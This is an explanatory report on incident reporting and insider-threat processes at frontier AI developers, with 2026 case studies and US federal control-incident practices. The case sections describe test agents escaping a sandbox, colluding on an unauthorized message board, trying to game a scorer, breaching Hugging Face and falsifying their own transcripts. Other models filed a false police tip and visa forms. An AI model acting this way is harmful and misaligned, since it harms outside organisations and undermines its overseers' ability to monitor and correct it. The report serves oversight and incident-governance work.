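# Incident reporting and insider-threat processes for frontier AI developers in critical infrastructure

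## What counts as an incident, an insider and critical infrastructure

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Incident reporting means telling a public authority that one of the company's AI systems has caused harm or broken a safety or security control, or that somebody has broken into the system. An insider-threat programme vets the people an organization has let in, limits and monitors their access, and investigates when something looks wrong. Nuclear plants and airlines have reported incidents for decades, but AI developers have barely started. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the field in July 2025, when only China and the European Union had adopted a reporting duty for general-purpose AI. Several US states have passed laws since.

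Much of the concern behind these laws is about critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health care and communications whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health. Recent US government documents use the term "super intelligence" or "SI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it implies nothing about how capable a system is.

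### Three links between developers and infrastructure

The most obvious link between frontier AI and critical infrastructure is that the models run inside it. A utility might use a model to forecast demand, and a hospital might use one to sort incoming patients. In a notice on securing AI data, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), which helps operators protect such systems, described AI as increasingly integrated into essential operations. Even a technically secure system can do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which draws on the plans of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

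Models can also attack infrastructure. The software that runs pumps and substations contains undiscovered flaws, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects malicious actors to have, in the near term, frontier models that can find them. Defenders can use the same skill. Under a 2026 executive order, the US Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators scan software for flaws and decide which repairs go out first, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. An attack can also happen without a human attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of AI agents that manipulate physical actuators, the motors and valves that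 software controls, without authorization.

A government may also treat the developer as part of the infrastructure. If enough hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on the same few models, an outage at one developer would disrupt all of them at once. That would be a reason to give the developer the same duties as an infrastructure operator, but it doesn't show whether US law already does so.

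### What outsiders cannot see

Governments want reports because developers know things that outsiders cannot observe. If an agent leaves its test environment overnight and staff stop it in the morning, the only traces may be in the company's own logs. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, so they will miss such an event. The systems of most concern may also have no customers who could complain. CISA said that the October 2026 practices are aimed particularly at pre-release agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

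Medical device reporting gives a rough idea of how many reports a legal duty can produce. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to file them.

A developer sees only some of the signs of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these signs are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, and that none of them sees everything. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A water utility, for example, will know that its pressure has dropped well before the developer of the responsible model does. A duty that binds only developers will therefore leave gaps,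 and developers need a way for outsiders to contact them.

### Hazard, near miss and harm event

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A developer has built a new agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and wants to know whether it could break into a water utility. The developer builds a mock utility inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to outside networks. An engineer mistypes a firewall rule and leaves a route to the internet open.

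The open route is a hazard, a condition that could contribute to harm, and it may exist for months. Wei and Heim add a stage called a situation, which begins when the hazard meets its surroundings, here when the agent starts to run while the route is open. The agent then finds the route, reaches the login page of a real utility's pump controls and tries three passwords. All three fail, an alarm goes off and staff end the run. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It would have been a harm event if the third password had worked and the agent had switched off the pumps, leaving a town without water for a day.

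The last two cases differ only in a password; the firewall, the monitoring and the instructions to the agent were the same. An investigator could therefore learn nearly as much from the near miss as from the disaster, with far less harm done. Near misses are also much more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures come from health care. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, where the ratio could be quite different.

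The word "incident" has no settled meaning. Wei and Heim apply it to both near misses and harm events. Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of definitions shows that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act reserve it for harm that has happened. Both include disruption of critical infrastructure among the harms. The US agencies' category of control incident covers cases in which an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside was harmed. So the three failed passwords are an incident for Wei and Heim, probably not one for the OECD, and very likely a control incident for the US agencies. Incident counts from two sources may therefore measure different things, and it helps to check their definitions before comparing them.

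Another distinction is between safety and security. Wei and Heim define safety measures as those that protect outsiders from the AI system, and security measures as those that protect the system from outsiders. The theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is a security incident even if the thief never runs the model. Wei and Heim leave security incidents out of their study, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The wider scope makes more sense for a frontier developer, because someone can later use a stolen model to do the damage that the safety rules were meant to prevent.

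### Reporting, sharing and response

People often say "incident reporting" when they mean something else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
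|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set time | From the moment staff identify an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

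In the water case, response means that the developer ends the run, closes the route and warns the utility. Reporting means formally notifying the authority named in law. Information sharing means telling competitors how the agent found the route, so that they can check their own firewalls.

The Forum draws practical advice from the distinction. A legal duty to report does not create the staff who can act on a report. And if joining a sharing group can set off reporting duties, companies will say less in the group. Both points seem right. More open to dispute is its view that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels because they fall below the threshold for formal reports. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold. (The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory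 reporting itself.)

The Forum's view is supported by the argument that too many minor reports can make serious ones easy to miss. However, Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 companies joined a voluntary scheme on US railways. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because developers compete hard and disclose little about their models. Sidhu and colleagues cite some researchers who want the mandatory system to include near misses. A sensible compromise would require developers to report a few kinds of serious near miss, such as an AI agent's attempt to get into a real utility's systems, and leave the rest to voluntary channels.

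### The parts of a reporting process

Any reporting process needs a trigger, a description of the events that must be reported. Lawmakers can write it as a list of event types, a level of harm or a breach of procedure. Companies exploit loose wording. Wei and Heim recount how car makers under investigation by the US road-safety regulator denied that certain faults were related to safety; one of them later recalled vehicles for those same faults. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their data-breach rules, and companies then did not disclose breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. In the water case, the trigger "unauthorized access to another organization's system" would not cover the failed passwords, but "attempted access" would.

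A notification deadline depends on the time allowed and the event that starts the clock. Suppose the agent reached the login page on Friday night, an engineer read the alert on Monday night, and the company's lawyers concluded on Thursday night that the event qualified. A 72-hour limit runs out on Monday night if it starts at the occurrence, on Thursday night if it starts at detection, and on Sunday night if it starts at the lawyers' finding. Starting the clock at the lawyers' finding gives a company a reason to delay the legal analysis.

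The Frontier Model Forum objects to short deadlines that require a finished root-cause analysis, because they produce unreliable reports. A root-cause analysis is an investigation of the technical and organizational conditions behind an incident. Phased reporting, which Wei and Heim suggest for severe AI incidents, answers most of this objection. The company sends a brief first notice so that the authority can decide whether to step in, then amends it as the investigation proceeds.

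Sidhu and colleagues compared the content of the templates from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. All three cover when the incident happened, which system was involved, what caused it and what harm followed. They differ on how much a company must explain at first. The Commission initially asks only for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes for the final report, while the OECD asks for detailed causal categories immediately. An incident's "end date" can be ambiguous, because it could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

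Who receives the reports affects what companies will say. A regulator can punish, which suits a system meant to hold companies to account. An agency without that power tends to win more trust and is better placed to collect lessons. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both aims, and they suggest separate channels for each. A single office can still take reports for several agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency responsible.

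Confidentiality matters for the same reason. A reporting system can be open, confidential (the recipient knows who reported but withholds the name) or anonymous. Fear of reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. The drawback of full anonymity is that investigators cannot ask the reporter follow-up questions.

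The recipient of a report can follow up by warning others, publishing information, auditing the company or taking action against it. Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that a duty to report changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which mandatory notice to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The AI field is less prepared to learn from incidents, as it has not yet agreed on how to investigate them or classify their causes.

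### Insiders

Many of the people who could cause an incident at a developer are insiders. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organization's resources. This includes former employees, and CISA's examples also include contractors, vendors and repair staff. At a frontier developer, the definition would include researchers, technicians from a cloud provider and outside testers with early access to a model. It covers only people, though a software vendor's security chief argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that it should also include AI agents.

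CISA defines insider threat as the threat that insiders will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Malicious insiders intend harm, for gain or out of a grievance, and sometimes work with an outside criminal group. In its revised guide of September 2026, CISA warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters (Security Today, *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*, 2026). Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for example by holding a secure door open for a stranger or putting off a security update.

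A manipulated insider acts for somebody else without realizing it. CISA has no separate heading for manipulated insiders and lists an employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email under accidents. They should have their own name because AI makes the deception easier. The revised guide describes attackers who deceive staff with AI-written emails or deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. An engineer who hands over a password after a video call with someone who looks like her manager has not knowingly broken a rule.

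The kinds of insider call for different treatment, though tight access limits reduce the damage from all of them. Monitoring for suspicious intent will do little to catch the engineer on the video call, because she intends no harm. It helps if she tells the security team within minutes, but she is less likely to do so if she expects to lose her job for it.

Insider cases and AI incidents can also be hard to tell apart. An employee might hide a backdoor in a model (a concealed trigger that makes it behave in a chosen way), and an agent built on that model might later attack a utility. NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent's actions in such a case as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. But in the first hours, the logs may look similar whether a person planned the attack or the agent began it unprompted. The team that investigates staff and the team that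 investigates models will need the same evidence.

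## The Hugging Face, Medicare and Philadelphia police incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. By October, public bodies in Australia and the United States had learned that AI agents had also acted on real websites: Australia's Medicare portal, a Philadelphia police tip page and the State Department's visa site. Each affected body learned of the activity weeks or months after it happened.

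A long delay can mean that the developer didn't know what its agents had done, or that it knew and hadn't told anyone. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to find out when the agent acted, when the developer noticed, and when it told the people affected.

### How two companies traced the same attack

From 8 July, agents running on OpenAI models got out of a sandbox and reached the internet. OpenAI was using the sandbox to run ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards in place, was responsible for a smaller part.

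Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. They also misused a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and a user account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but that it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell from them which model had been used.

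OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the keys while cleaning up after the attack. It added that its own investigation had found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

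Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attacker did, and OpenAI had a record of who the attacker was. This is the scattering of evidence that Sidhu and colleagues describe. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by 17 July, the two security teams could have identified the attacker three days earlier by routinely exchanging such clues.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the probable link on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. The Record reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

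Soon afterwards, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the breach, depending on state laws. They also listed what the first announcement had left out: how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, how quickly it warned the victims and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

### Warnings before the attack

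OpenAI said in August that its staff and monitoring tools had detected related behaviour at least three times before the attack.

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
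| 5 July | A shared internal service had failed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access keys and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, a day later, found the link with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a list of warnings compiled after an attack leaves out the alerts that led nowhere, so the important ones look more obvious than they were at the time.

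Even so, a lack of information does not easily explain the decision of 27 June. The responders had worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, but judged this unimportant. OpenAI has since written that agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and this seems to be what went wrong. The on-call staff would have had a procedure to follow if an outside hacker had done the same things, but they had no clear rule for an agent under test.

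The response on 5 July shows the same gap. OpenAI treated the event as a software security problem and handled that part quickly, repairing the service and telling the vendor about the flaw on 6 July, a day after the investigation began. Security teams customarily report flaws to the software's maker, but no comparable custom covered the agents that had found and used this one. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

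These events also make it hard to say when OpenAI "detected" the incident. Counting from the alert of 19 July, the attack on Hugging Face went unnoticed for eight days. But OpenAI had known about the underlying behaviour since 27 June at the latest, two weeks before the attack began. Earlier still, on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face users' exposed keys to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but it was an unauthorized use of other people's accounts, and it happened 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July attack. If a reporting rule had covered serious near misses, Hugging Face might have learned of the May event in time to act.

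### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, released a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, these 700 made up the great majority of the agents active on the board, and about 60% of its messages and files concerned the attack.

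The trouble began when some agents received unintentionally impossible ExploitGym tasks and started looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. They then pooled their efforts. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Of 30 agent runs that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

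According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. In July, most people thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers, and Fortune (2026) and Arnold and Llerena described it that way. But the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that count as proof of success. They assumed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the codes honestly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated on the test without attacking Hugging Face.

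Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The later findings partly support this, but Wijk and colleagues also found agents that recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Intent is a poor test for whether an event should count as an incident, because Hugging Face had to replace its keys and search its systems whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

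### What the investigators could and could not see

Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence than outsiders usually get. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and step-by-step written reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, as OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts for the last visit.

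The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity is missing from the data. The investigators also had to reconstruct many of the times, and they don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

Agents had tampered with some of the evidence. They had looked for ways to edit or fake their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained successful falsifications. These were all small and probably don't affect the main findings, but investigators of future incidents will want logs from a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

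The limits on scope were more serious. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated the breach, and what OpenAI planned to fix. METR and Redwood can therefore vouch for what the agents did during the attack, but not for what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or how they made their decisions. The public has OpenAI's own account of those matters. CrowdStrike, a security company brought in by OpenAI, validated the key findings, and Hugging Face's announcement confirms some of the dates.

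OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the joint report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they flag in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

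There is little reason to doubt the investigators' figures, and OpenAI let them in when it could have refused. But an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access is in a weak position to criticize it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has said that a full independent inquiry would involve examining whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The August investigators had six days on site, and neither question was within their scope.

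### The false tip and the visa forms

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing old transcripts and urged other laboratories to do the same.

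Anthropic's first search covered only security tests in which the models should have had no internet access. It then searched a much broader range of tests, including some in which it had deliberately given Claude access to live websites. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article that quotes Anthropic's post at length, reports that in this wider search Anthropic first looked for other cases as serious as the three break-ins and found none. The company then looked for milder cases, in which a model had used a real website in ways that nobody intended.

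One of these incidents was a false tip about a murder. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, with a form for public tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

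The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, and no detective ever saw it. This prevented any harm to the case, but it also meant that nobody in the police department had reason to ask where the tip had come from. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Even a curious officer would have struggled to trace the tip, so only Anthropic could have told the police what had happened.

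The visa forms came from a different kind of test. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not open, the model looked for the genuine form, found it on the State Department's own site and submitted it there. The department received 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas. It processed none of them and said nobody had broken into its systems.

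The two cases differ in whether the model crossed a set boundary, which affects how a company should classify them. In the visa form test, the model was supposed to stay on the practice site and did not. Hoefer thinks this looks much like what the US agencies call a control incident. In the Philadelphia case, Claude did something foolish that its instructions had failed to forbid, so it is less clear that it broke through any control. The police still received a false witness statement. A company that asks only whether an agent broke a rule could miss incidents like this, where the company forgot to write the rule.

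Accounts of the visa case give different dates. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the last one to May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to that August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives the same order, and Hoefer also mentions May and August. August 2026 has more support as the date of the 19 applications, but it is not settled.

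The case looks very different depending on the year. If the 19 forms date from August 2025, they went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about a year. If they date from August 2026, a model submitted them while Anthropic was already reviewing old transcripts for this sort of behaviour, in a test the review had not yet reached. By then the company had publicly described three other incidents.

### Failure to detect and failure to tell

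The Medicare case has the longest delay of those with firm dates. An AI agent accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

The table compares the four incidents. Day counts are the differences between dates, and a dash marks a figure that cannot be calculated without a detection date.

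| Incident | Agent acted | Developer noticed | Affected body told | Days undetected | Days known but untold | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 19 July (alert) | 20 July | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – | 84 |
| False tip, Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Visa form, single | May 2026 | – | 8 October | – | – | 130–160 |
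| Visa forms, other 19 | August 2026 (August 2025 in PJ Media's account) | – | 8 October | – | – | 38–68 (or 403–433) |

Philadelphia is the only one of the three later cases in which the dates clearly separate the delay before the developer knew about the incident from the delay afterward. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives all three dates from the police statement. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and the company then took nine days to tell the police.

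If the law had required Anthropic to notify the police within 72 hours of detection, the police would have heard by 1 October, six days sooner than they did and 75 days after the model sent the form. If the 72 hours had run from the event instead, the deadline would have passed on 21 July, ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Substantially reducing the delay would have required faster monitoring, because even the strictest notification deadline would have had little effect.

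Anthropic's own transcripts presumably contained the record of the false tip all along. The delay in finding it must be partly due to the order of the review, which started with the security tests. The tip came from a routine exercise on ordinary web pages with one of the company's less capable models. Looking for the most dangerous cases first made sense, but it meant the mild ones went unnoticed for longer.

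The nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and published its report on 9 October. Dates this close together suggest that the company collected its cases and disclosed them together. That may be tidier for the company, and it lets the public see a pattern, but the police could have used the information as soon as Anthropic had it. If a similar tip had got past the spam filter, detectives might have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist. A short first notice, of the kind Wei and Heim suggest, would have been enough to prevent this.

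The Medicare dates don't show how much of the 84-day gap between the event and the report to the government passed before the developer detected the incident. The developer may have found out in early September and told the government almost at once, which would call for better monitoring. It may also have known in June and kept quiet over the summer, which would call for enforcement. This is a good reason for reporting forms to ask for the date of detection as well as the date of the event.

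Hugging Face had by far the shortest wait, mainly because of two circumstances rather than closer monitoring by OpenAI. First, the alert of 19 July was about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI, those actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without them, OpenAI could have taken much longer to discover the attack. Second, Hugging Face was a technology company with a capable security team, which had found and stopped the intrusion by itself. Staff who run a police tip page or a visa office are less likely to recognize an AI agent among their ordinary visitors.

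### Reactions and changes

The Philadelphia police said the two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" was "unacceptable". They told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards so that its tests could not affect city systems without the city's knowledge. The two sides met on 8 October, the day after Anthropic's first notice.

Anthropic wrote that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that Claude seemed to have been producing example content for its task without intending to mislead anyone. It added that it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful. According to HuffPost Greece, the White House's task force on advanced AI described the incidents as unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems. The published accounts do not support the word "fraudulent", since fraud normally requires an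 intent to deceive and none of them shows that anyone at Anthropic had such an intent.

The visa forms had political consequences out of proportion to the harm they did. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that they prompted the task force's first action. The task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. PJ Media pointed out that it named no penalty for developers who didn't comply. Within days, three federal agencies published voluntary practices on the same subject.

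Anthropic ended the automated process that produced the false tip and added another validation step for later tests. It has built tools that detect and block this sort of behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such cases. Previously it had done this only for security tests and some other high-risk ones. This is the most effective of the changes, since a model with no connection can't send a form to anybody. But while the ban lasts, Anthropic can't see how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers will use it. Anthropic says it has notified every agency involved and will report new cases as it finds them.

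OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model and closely related models was off. On 29 July they found one more version still in light use. OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find every running copy, which suggests that it lacked a complete list of where its most dangerous models were in use. A developer needs such a list before an incident happens.

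The longer-term changes address the missed warnings fairly directly. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for suspicious agent behaviour, such as attempts to bypass a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, with a set response for each level. It is also deciding in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Under rules like these, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to escalate the matter instead of settling it themselves. OpenAI also plans more automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which might have alerted the right people to the message board in May.

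The plan is less definite about telling victims. It mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate" and sets no deadline. OpenAI moved fast once it had made the connection with Hugging Face, so perhaps it sees no need for a deadline. The breach has led to a lawsuit from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit AI safety group. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

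## The US federal incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic published its report on the visa forms and the false police tip, NIST, NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents do things nobody told them to do. The practices are the fullest official description so far of how a frontier developer should handle an incident internally. The agencies again use "super intelligence" to mean AI.

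The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that only use such agents may also find the practices relevant.

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
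| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

Most of these practices are ordinary cybersecurity, and the Russian trade-press article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) describes them as a checklist of existing methods. But a few steps make sense only for AI, such as restarting a training run without teaching the model to hide what it does.

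### Control incidents and control near misses

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by their operator. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", and can define the task or keep humans in charge.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If a security team orders an agent to break into a server, the break-in is not a control incident. An attacker can also plant text in a web page or file to give the agent new orders, which is called prompt injection. The agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

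The word "implicit" widens the definition considerably. The false tip in Philadelphia broke no explicit rule, but a reasonable person could say it crossed an implicit limit, since nobody who asks a model to make up example tasks wants it to send the police a false witness statement. It is harder to say whether the tip was also "significant", because the definition sets no threshold for that.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. It comes earlier in the chain of events than the near misses that Wei and Heim describe, because a control incident can itself be harmless. In the water utility example, the event would have been a control near miss if staff had stopped the agent when it found the open route, before it tried any passwords.

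The agencies also explain how a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. Many events are both, as these examples show:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company's server unprompted | Yes | Yes |
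| An agent spends its operator's money without permission | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A thief copies model weights | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a server because of a prompt injection | Not as the primary cause | Yes |

NIST staff had already proposed a similar division at a workshop in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI systems from incidents that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of the second group required that someone had suffered harm. The October definition does not, so a developer that follows it cannot omit an escaped agent from its records just because the agent did no damage.

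### Preparing for an incident

An invented case shows how the stages fit together. A developer is training an agent to forecast electricity demand. A power company has supplied five years of data but held back the latest month, and the developer scores 40 copies of the agent on how well they predict demand in that month. One of the data files mistakenly includes a password for the power company's server. The developer's network rules still allow connections to that server because engineers used it to transfer the data and nobody removed the permission afterwards. One night, a copy of the agent finds the password, logs in and downloads the withheld month, and its forecasts become almost perfect.

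Good preparation would probably have prevented this. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs, limit its network connections to a short list of approved addresses, and route those connections through a monitored gateway. They also recommend using fresh infrastructure for each run where possible and letting agents communicate with one another only through intended channels. That last rule would have prohibited the improvised message board at OpenAI. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Before the run, an engineer who took that seriously would have checked what an agent could do with each approved address.

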